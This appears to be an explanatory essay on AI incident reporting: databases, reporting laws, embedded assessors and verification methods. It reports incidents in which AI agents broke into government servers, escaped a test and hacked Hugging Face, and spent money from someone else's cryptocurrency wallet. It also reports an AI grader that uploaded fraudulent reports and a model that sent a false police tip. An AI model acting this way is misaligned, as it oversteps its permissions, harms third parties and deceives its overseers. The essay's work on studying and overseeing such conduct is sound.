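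If a gang uses one fake video in ten scams, an editor could reasonably record one incident or ten. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and found this kind of ambiguity hard to avoid. The 2026 rules allow an entry for a whole campaign alongside entries for separate events within it, so a simple total may count some harms twice.

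### Three public collections

By the autumn of 2026, incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had passed 1,700. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards in September 2026.

Much of this difference comes from how the two collections find and define events. The OECD's software scans news outlets continuously, whereas people decide what goes into the AI Incident Database. The OECD also counts *hazards*, events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet. For example, its monitor classified the development and funding of some AI-enabled weapons as a hazard, with a short explanation that the OECD labels as AI-generated. The AI Incident Database would probably treat that as a general concern, because nothing had happened to anybody.

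The OECD's definition of an *incident* is narrower. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD also wants governments to collect reports in a common format. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible fields from four existing systems and kept 29. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, the AI system's part in the event, the severity, the type of harm, and some information about who is reporting. The date, the country, the name of the system and the organisation behind it are optional.

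This makes reporting easier for someone who knows little about the system, such as a patient who received bad advice from a hospital's chatbot. But a valid report of a serious injury could omit when and where it happened and whose AI was involved. An official could do little with such a report, and would struggle to tell whether two of them described the same event. The framework does let governments make more fields mandatory.

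The third collection, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to classify the entries in the AI Incident Database by severity, cause, type of risk and probable risk level under the EU's AI Act. Users can see patterns that would take a long time to find by reading, but the tracker gathers no reports of its own, so it lacks any incident missing from the database. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the project behind the tracker, voluntary reporting biases the sample.

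### Why a rising count may mean little

Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, reports that it added 108 entries from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 in the next three months, and 148 from May to July. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people, because reports of fake election videos there had prompted Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases. That search accounts for more than a third of the increase from the previous three months. Atherton warns readers against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

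Yearly totals have the same problem. RockCyber, a security firm, cites Stanford University's AI Index for totals of 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. TechRound gives 346 for 2025, from the same database. Counts taken on different dates can differ because editors keep adding old events. For example, one entry added in the summer of 2026 has an incident date in January 2020. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that figures for past years keep changing.

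Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming safer, because that also requires a *denominator*, the amount AI was used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents complete 1 billion tasks in one year and 4 billion in the next, and that a database records 200 incidents and then 300. The count rises by 50 per cent, but the rate falls from 200 incidents per billion tasks to 75, a drop of more than 60 per cent.

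Changes in press coverage can also hide a fall in the number of harmful events. If journalists wrote about one event in ten in the first year and one in five in the second, the database's 200 and 300 entries would represent 2,000 events and then 1,500. The database would show an increase although both the number and the rate had fallen. With different assumptions, the same entries could hide a rate that was rising quickly.

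The OECD publishes one ratio, incidents as a share of all AI news. It reports that this share has fallen, although incidents seem to be getting more media attention. The ratio isn't a rate of harm, because it would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' stock prices.

Companies have some of the missing figures, such as how many tasks their agents complete, but generally don't have to publish them. Self-driving cars are a partial exception. American operators must report crashes to the federal road safety agency, and some publish the distance their cars have driven, so researchers can calculate crashes per million miles.

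### When coders disagree

Classifying incidents is also harder than it looks. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents from the same reports. The project measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The measure penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-step difference counts nine times as much as a one-step difference.

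The reviewers' agreement scored 0.31 on the severity of the harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI Act, which are conventionally labelled "fair" and "moderate". With only two reviewers and ten incidents, these figures could easily change in a larger study. Still, several reporting laws depend on whether a harm was "serious". If experts often disagree about severity, a company and a regulator could honestly disagree about whether the company had to report.

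Language models did about as well as the reviewers on most of the classifications, but four of the eight models initially did worse than chance on the EU risk level. After the team added five clarifications to the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on all five classifications. However, the team tested it on the same ten incidents they had used to write the clarifications. Clearer instructions seem to help, as Petty's standard forms did.

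Opus 4.6 also gave the same answer 94 per cent of the time when the team ran it repeatedly, compared with 69 per cent for the least consistent model. An office could get uniform records by using one model for everything, but they might not be replicable, because an office with a different model might classify the same events differently. Uniform records could also be inaccurate, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

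### What companies must report by law

Reporting laws require companies to report incidents whether or not journalists find out about them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 survey of proposals, describes general support for incident reporting but different and sometimes conflicting recommendations for its design. The laws in force also differ, mainly in how quickly a company must report.

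| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 for a death, and 2 for a widespread breach of rights or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
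| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, from January 2027 |

In the EU, a *serious incident* is one that leads directly or indirectly to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Article 73 requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. This rule probably has little practical effect yet, since the July amendments postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems.

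Article 55 already applies, but its reporting deadline is vague. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and most other large developers have signed, sets specific deadlines of 2 to 15 days. A serious cybersecurity breach, for example, requires a first report within five days.

California's law shares New York's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers actual harm and models that deceive their developers. Both laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California's first yearly summary, with anonymised totals, is due in January 2027, a year before New York's. The EU's Act doesn't require the Commission to publish the reports it gets. For now, outsiders can't tell how many reports companies have filed, if any. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states at least share the reports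 with one another confidentially.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent got the Medicare website's server to run its commands. It then read some internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI later said it had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

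Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government gave to parliament:

- By 12 August, 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally. The team found it during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs.
- On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, takes security tips from the public.
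- On 11 September, nearly 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's staff noticed it during a daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September they confirmed that the weakness was real.
- It took nine days from the email for word to reach the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It named four agencies whose websites its models had accessed in June, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*.

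The AI Incident Database lists the breach as incident 1707. The database relies on public sources, so it could not have included the breach before September. The entry is dated 18 June, not 19 June, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States. A researcher matching records by date could mistake the breach for two separate events. An editor would also have to decide whether to count the four agencies as one incident or four.

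The OECD's monitor would have picked up the breach once newspapers covered it, but the breach could be either an incident or a hazard under the OECD's definitions. The agent entered a government server and left a file there, which might count as harm to property and make the breach an incident. If not, it is a hazard, because the same access could have led to something worse.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* would have received the case from the AI Incident Database. Its coders would have had to decide whether the event happened before or after deployment, because OpenAI hadn't released the model but the agent was already working on the open internet. An older version of the tracker classed only 2 per cent of incidents as pre-deployment. Events inside laboratories are probably much more common than that figure suggests, since journalists rarely hear about them.

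The state laws would probably not have required a report. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was nowhere near a billion dollars, and the agent deceived an Australian server, not OpenAI. If the breach had qualified, then counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had until 27 August to tell California. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August if its law had been in force.

Europe's code of practice is the most likely to cover it, because its category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks. The five days for reporting would have ended on 17 August. But OpenAI could argue that the breach was not serious, or that a breach in Australia did not concern the EU, and nobody outside would know whether the company had filed a report.

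So the scheme most likely to record the breach had no legal force, and it recorded the breach about three months late. A shorter legal deadline would have removed at most the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because these deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident. Shortening that first delay would require a rule on how soon companies must review their agents' logs.

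The notice also went to an inbox for tips from the public, and Australian officials then took more than a week to report it to their superiors. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that no working criteria exist for deciding when a country should raise an AI incident internationally. A company that wants to report to a foreign government may not know whom to contact.

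### What companies have published themselves

Most of what the public knows about incidents inside AI companies comes from the companies' own announcements. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI then set up a page for reports of *misalignment*, cases where a model does something its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports.

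A month later there were 19. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of the events dated from May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one case, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model that needed to make a payment found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet online and spent money from it, writing in its reasoning log that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

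In the latest case, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation. This case may come closest to the deception that California and New York require developers to report, although the state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

These reports contain details that no journalist could have obtained, including the models' written reasoning. But OpenAI decides which events to publish and which to label "critical", and it can leave out facts that others need. For example, the hospital report doesn't name the government website, so an editor at the AI Incident Database can't easily tell whether the report describes one of the Australian cases or a new one.

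Anthropic published a similar account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on 9 October. In July its Claude Haiku 4.5 model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's October 2026 article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* reports that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

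None of the reporting laws clearly covers this case. It might count as near harm under the AI Incident Database's rules, since the spam label came from outside the model. An editor would have to judge whether, without the label, detectives would have wasted time on the tip or questioned an innocent person.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

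The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of it because the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over and began running the *Aviation Safety Reporting System*. NASA's analysts read each report, remove anything that could identify the sender, and put a selection in a public database.

The FAA also won't fine or suspend a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within ten days, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

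NASA's aviation reporting system has collected more than two million reports and now gets about 100,000 a year. The AI Incident Database added 365 entries in the nine months to July 2026, roughly what NASA receives in a day and a half. The comparison is loose, because many of NASA's reports concern minor slips that would never make the news. But the system exists to collect such slips, since they can reveal a confusing chart or a badly designed runway before anybody dies.

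It is hard to say how much of this reporting is due to immunity and how much to pilots' professional culture. Denmark gives a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, who worked for the country's air traffic control service, wrote that controllers' reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. At least some of the increase almost certainly came from fuller reporting rather than more dangerous flying.

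The drawback is that some people escape punishment. The FAA can't use a report sent to NASA as evidence against the pilot who wrote it, and because NASA removes the names, a passenger can't use the database to find out who made a mistake. Separate rules for accidents limit this problem. Airlines must notify federal investigators of an accident immediately, and the investigators publish what they find.

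New York and California have copied the confidentiality but not the immunity. A developer that files a report gives information to the state that can fine it, much as pilots did under the FAA's 1975 scheme. Copying the immunity would be risky, though. A pilot who reports a slip is usually admitting a personal error, whereas an AI company might have decided to save money by not monitoring its agents, and immunity could protect that decision.

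A legislature could protect employees instead, so that an engineer who reports the weekend agent keeps their job while the company can still face a fine. It could also offer companies access to other developers' reports instead of immunity. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest limiting that access to developers that share information about risks themselves. This would give a company a reason to join, but not necessarily to share its most embarrassing cases.

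Aviation also has several reporting channels, and *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) recommends the same for AI. It proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports. Each kind would catch some events that the others miss. For instance, the Philadelphia police could have reported a suspicious tip even though no law required Anthropic to report it.

### The five tests

It is somewhat difficult to match records of the same event across incident databases. The AI Incident Database gives each event a number and redirects duplicates, but the OECD's monitor, OpenAI's page and the state offices don't use those numbers. Without a common identifier, or at least a place, an exact time and a named system, people can only guess which entries match.

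Incident databases do worse on replicability. Two people recording the same incident would usually agree on who made the system and when a newspaper reported its failure, but much less on how severe the incident was. Severity often determines whether a company has to report an incident at all.

Mandatory reports are the best at identifying who is accountable, because the developer files them. The AI Incident Database lists the alleged developer and deployer where possible. In the OECD's common format, a reporter can omit both.

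What people know about an incident changes after it happens. Editors can attach later court rulings and corrections to an entry if they have the time and money. The AI Incident Database has described its need for lasting funding and its search for paying partners. European providers can file an incomplete first report and finish it later, so officials get some information early.

An entry in a public incident database has no legal effect on the company whose product it describes, although a lawyer or regulator may find the case that way. A company can face a penalty for failing to file a mandatory report, at least if it is large enough, but the report itself doesn't establish that anybody broke a rule.

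## Linking the records and checking that they are true

A mandatory incident report names the company that filed it. Officials may also need to know which model was involved and whether it has failed elsewhere, which requires matching the report with entries in other records. They need a reason to trust those entries, because companies and agencies write most of them about themselves.

### Tracing one incident

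Suppose that in March 2028 a pharmacy chain in Albany, New York, uses an ordering assistant called RefillDesk. One night the assistant misreads a supplier's notice as a recall and cancels 1,900 insulin orders, and two patients end up in hospital. The Texas software firm that sells RefillDesk rents the underlying model from a large AI developer. The same week, a group of clinics in Munich loses a batch of orders in much the same way. The clinics' software has a different name but runs on the same model.

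An investigator in Albany wants to know whether the fault lies in RefillDesk or in the model, because a fault in the model could affect hundreds of other products.

| Link to establish | Where the answer is | Where the trail breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Incident to system | News reports and incident databases | Each database has its own numbering, and the OECD's common format makes the system's name optional |
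| System to model version | The Texas firm's contract and logs | No official record shows which version answered |
| Model version to developer | The developer's website and the EU's list of models | New York lists developers but not models, and the EU treats later versions as the same model |
| Developer to training run | The developer's logs, and perhaps its notice to the European Commission | Training runs have no shared number |
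| Training run to chips | The developer's logs and its contracts with data centres | Export licences identify buyers and shipments, not runs |

With a court order, the investigator could probably complete all five steps. But the result would be one case file in Albany. An investigator in Munich would have to repeat the work, and neither would have any particular reason to contact the other.

Unreleased models are even harder to trace because they have no product name for outsiders to search for. Narayan recounts that most of the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of an internal research model.

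### What would join the records

Companies are the easiest to link across records, because a suitable code already exists. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out which firms owed what to whom, so governments backed a 20-character *Legal Entity Identifier* for companies that trade in financial markets. New York, California and the European Commission could ask developers to put it on every filing.

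Developers could identify each model version by a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a different one. A developer can publish the hash without revealing anything useful about the weights. If the developer's servers attached the hash to every answer, the investigators in Albany and Munich would find the same code in both sets of logs.

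Developers often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. This changes the hash even though the model behaves nearly the same, so a register would have to record which earlier version each new version was made from. Outsiders also can't calculate the hash of a model that runs only on the developer's servers, so they would have to trust the developer to attach the right one.

Shared codes don't help much if each office means something different by "model" or "incident". California and New York already share most of their definitions. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), those two states and Illinois will let developers meet some state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. A single federal form could then serve all three states, but Congress hasn't passed a comprehensive law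 that would create such a form.

The main international attempt at a common format is a questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7 countries, based on a code of conduct they agreed in 2023. In one response to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation answers "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks. When asked about its measures of risk, it lists several kinds, such as how often outputs are flagged, and refers readers to its other publications. A reader could not tell from two such responses which organisation's systems fail more often.

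The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a related problem in an OpenAI policy framework that calls for comparable transparency reports, among other things. The institute describes the framework as "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Companies can't file comparable figures until somebody has decided what they should measure and how.

Offices also need a safe way to exchange confidential filings. Narayan proposes that states share frontier safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use, which would not require new legislation. The best-known platform of this kind is the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, where states license mortgage lenders. It gives each company one number that every state uses, so it could help with identifiers as well as security. Federal law lets officials who oversee financial services share information through the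 system without losing confidentiality, but California's AI reports go to an emergency services office, which might fall outside that protection.

The office that receives the records must also be able to use them. Kolt and colleagues list information security, technical competence, legal authority and independence as the main requirements, and describe the combination as new for governments. A state with only two AI specialists could learn very little from the filings, even if it received every one in the country.

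### Checking what companies report

Linking records can expose some false entries, because two accounts of the same event may conflict. But if both accounts come from the same developer, they will probably agree even if they are false.

Legislators usually start with penalties for false statements. California forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The EU can also impose fines for giving the Commission misleading information. How much these penalties deter companies depends on the chance of getting caught. If a company puts that chance at 5 per cent, a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $50,000.

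ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group, argues that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Whistleblowers can reveal information that reporting forms don't cover. California protects employees whose work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but an engineer on another team may have to rely on more general laws. Company policies fill part of this gap. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, rated OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive among frontier developers and called on the others to publish theirs. Still, whistleblowing depends on somebody noticing a problem and being willing to risk their job to report it.

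Data is more dependable when it comes from somebody with no stake in the answer. In a 2011 paper, Henrik Kleven and colleagues studied audits of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. They found almost no evasion on income that employers and banks had also reported to the tax office, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported.

Cloud companies and electricity suppliers could play the same role for AI as the employer. Suppose a developer reports that a run took 8 × 10^25 operations, just below New York's threshold. The cloud company's invoice shows 100,000 chips for 45 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At full speed they would have performed 3.9 × 10^26 operations, so the developer's figure implies a utilisation of only 21 per cent, about half of what Meta reported for its largest Llama model. An official could then ask why utilisation was so low.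 The gap doesn't prove that the developer lied, since the run may have gone badly. The check fails if the developer owns the data centre and writes both records.

### Assessors inside the companies

An *embedded assessor* is an outsider who works inside a company with access to its internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. Such testing also can't show whether a company monitors every internal use of its models.

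In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require redactions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports.

In August, METR began assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, compute and staffing. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. METR concluded that the models were probably improving about twice as fast as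 before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

The assessors also found that Anthropic's public and internal accounts differed. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the internal version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the internal figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence may have been accurate, but it gave readers a different impression. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

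Readers can't check most of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", which the company said could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence involved. These terms are better than those for an earlier, lighter review, which METR published in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed that review's publication altogether, although it made no redactions.

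OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out each organization's terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes much of the rest.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it sees | Limits on publishing |
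|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up research, and the company's risk reports | Internal tools, data and staff | Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can say that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
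| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during the largest run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from successful attempts | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
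| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen.

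Apollo Research can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The limit on Transluce matters more, because several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that outsiders couldn't use. But a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, so OpenAI's managers won't be the only people to see them.

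Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Professional rules would probably bar an accountant in that position from auditing the company. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. This seems the stronger objection, because a bank can't dismiss its government examiner. Legislation could fix this, and OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* notes that Illinois already requires independent verification of key disclosures.

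Attackers could also steal a developer's secrets from its assessors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried but failed to reach its internal data in May.

Better access doesn't settle what assessors should check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Auditors can check a balance sheet because accountants agree on what counts as cash. But AI companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could show to be true or false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

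### How nuclear inspectors test a declaration

Nuclear inspectors do have a claim they can test, because states declare their material by weight. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Operators keep accounts of what enters and leaves each plant, and periodically measure everything on site. Inspectors examine the accounts and take measurements of their own. They then calculate the *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

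MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 190 kg, and measures 504 kg at the end. It should have 510 kg according to its accounts, so 6 kg is unaccounted for.

Some difference is normal, since no scale or chemical test is perfect. If each of the four figures has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 1 kg, and the errors are independent, the typical error in MUF is:

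σ = √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 kg

A 6 kg shortage is three times σ. Measurement error alone would produce a shortage that large only about once in 700 periods, so inspectors would demand an explanation. If each figure had a typical error of 3 kg instead, σ would be 6 kg, and measurement error alone would produce a shortage of 6 kg or more in about one period in six.

The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. If inspectors investigate any shortage above 2σ, they would notice the theft of 8 kg about 98 per cent of the time in the more precise plant, but only about 25 per cent of the time in the less precise one. The precision of the measurements therefore determines how much a thief can take unnoticed.

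A shortage doesn't prove theft, either. By 1994, about 70 kg of plutonium had built up as residue inside equipment at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, and the operators could only estimate its weight. They had to clean out the equipment to show that most of the plutonium was still there.

MUF also cannot reveal material that a state never declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq passed inspections at its declared sites while running a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The IAEA responded with the 1997 Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and broader access in countries that accept it.

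### Chips can be counted, weights can be copied

The same sum works for chips, and in some ways it works better, because counting has almost no measurement error and serial numbers show exactly which chips are missing. If a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and scraps 5,000, it should end the year with 115,000. If inspectors find 114,600, then 400 are missing. Inspectors don't need to count every chip to detect a loss like this. If they picked about 860 serial numbers at random from the list and asked to see those chips, they would have a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one of the missing ones.

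Losing 400 chips matters much less than losing 8 kg of plutonium, because the chips would need almost 20 years to perform 10^26 operations at the speed and utilisation used in the earlier examples. An agreement could tolerate small losses at each site, as long as someone added them up across sites. As in Iraq, though, even a perfect count at declared data centres would not reveal an undeclared one.

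Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. They could check this by accounting for chip time, much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium by weight. In 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If the operator's records account for 60 million, the other 12 million could have supplied about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, enough to cross the EU's threshold. Breakdowns and idling will explain some of the gap, as measurement error does in a plutonium plant. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the recorded hours in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they are training, and inspectors could then rerun short pieces of the declared training to see whether it produces those snapshots.

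Governments would not want rivals to read their models or data during such checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, looks for ways to confirm that a country is following the rules without exposing its secrets. It describes six largely independent approaches, which use security features built into chips, separate devices attached to them, and people, for example through whistleblower programmes. None is reliable alone, so it makes sense to use several. If each missed a violation half the time and their failures were independent, all six would miss it only one time in 64. But a government determined to cheat would try to defeat several at once, and engineers have not yet built or properly tested some of the devices.

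Nuclear material accounting does not carry over to model weights. It can reveal a theft of plutonium because the plant has less of it afterwards, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place with the same hash, so the equivalent of material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Developers can make a model harder to copy by limiting who can open its file and how quickly data can leave the building, and inspectors can check those limits. Inspectors can also use a hash to confirm that a particular copy matches a declared model, but they cannot show that no other copy exists. An agreement between governments could therefore limit the training of new models far more reliably than it could control who holds existing ones.

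## Governing without a register, and the harm a register can do

Italy had no register of AI models or developers in March 2023, when its data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT. The Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which covers companies that handle personal data whatever technology they use. American regulators and courts have also acted against AI companies under laws much older than chatbots. These cases are the most direct test of whether governments need AI records before they can enforce anything.

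### Italy's ban and Italy's fine

On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations, according to PPC Land. Users could see the problem on their own screens, so nobody needed an incident database to find it. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened its case ten days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes how, within weeks of its ban on ChatGPT, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people keep their data out of training, and introduced age checks.

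The Garante took much longer to fine OpenAI, announcing a €15 million penalty in December 2024, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without a proper legal basis, told users too little about this, failed to check their ages, and failed to notify the regulator of the March breach. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

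The court annulled the order on jurisdiction, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a recognised main office in the EU answers mostly to that country's regulator, even for what it does in other member states. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the breach, and Ireland's regulator formally recognised it in February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish earlier conduct. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) explains that the court rejected this argument because the Garante had not issued its final decision when Ireland recognised the subsidiary. The case has passed to Ireland, and the allegations remain undecided.

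The record that settled the case was of a company's office, not an AI system. It determined which country had jurisdiction, much as a surveyed line determined which American colony could sell a farm.

The ban is good evidence that a government can change an AI company's behaviour quickly with very few records. In August 2024, Ireland's regulator similarly asked the High Court to stop the social network X from training its Grok chatbot on European users' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. Formal penalties have been much rarer. Regulators in several other countries investigated ChatGPT's launch, but by March 2026 none had published a final decision, according to Cross-Border Data Forum.

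Data protection law also covers only some of what can go wrong. If a model helped someone design a virus without using personal data, the law would give a regulator little basis to act. And if the March breach had been visible only in OpenAI's logs, the Garante would have depended on OpenAI to notify it, which the Garante says OpenAI never did.

### Deleting a model

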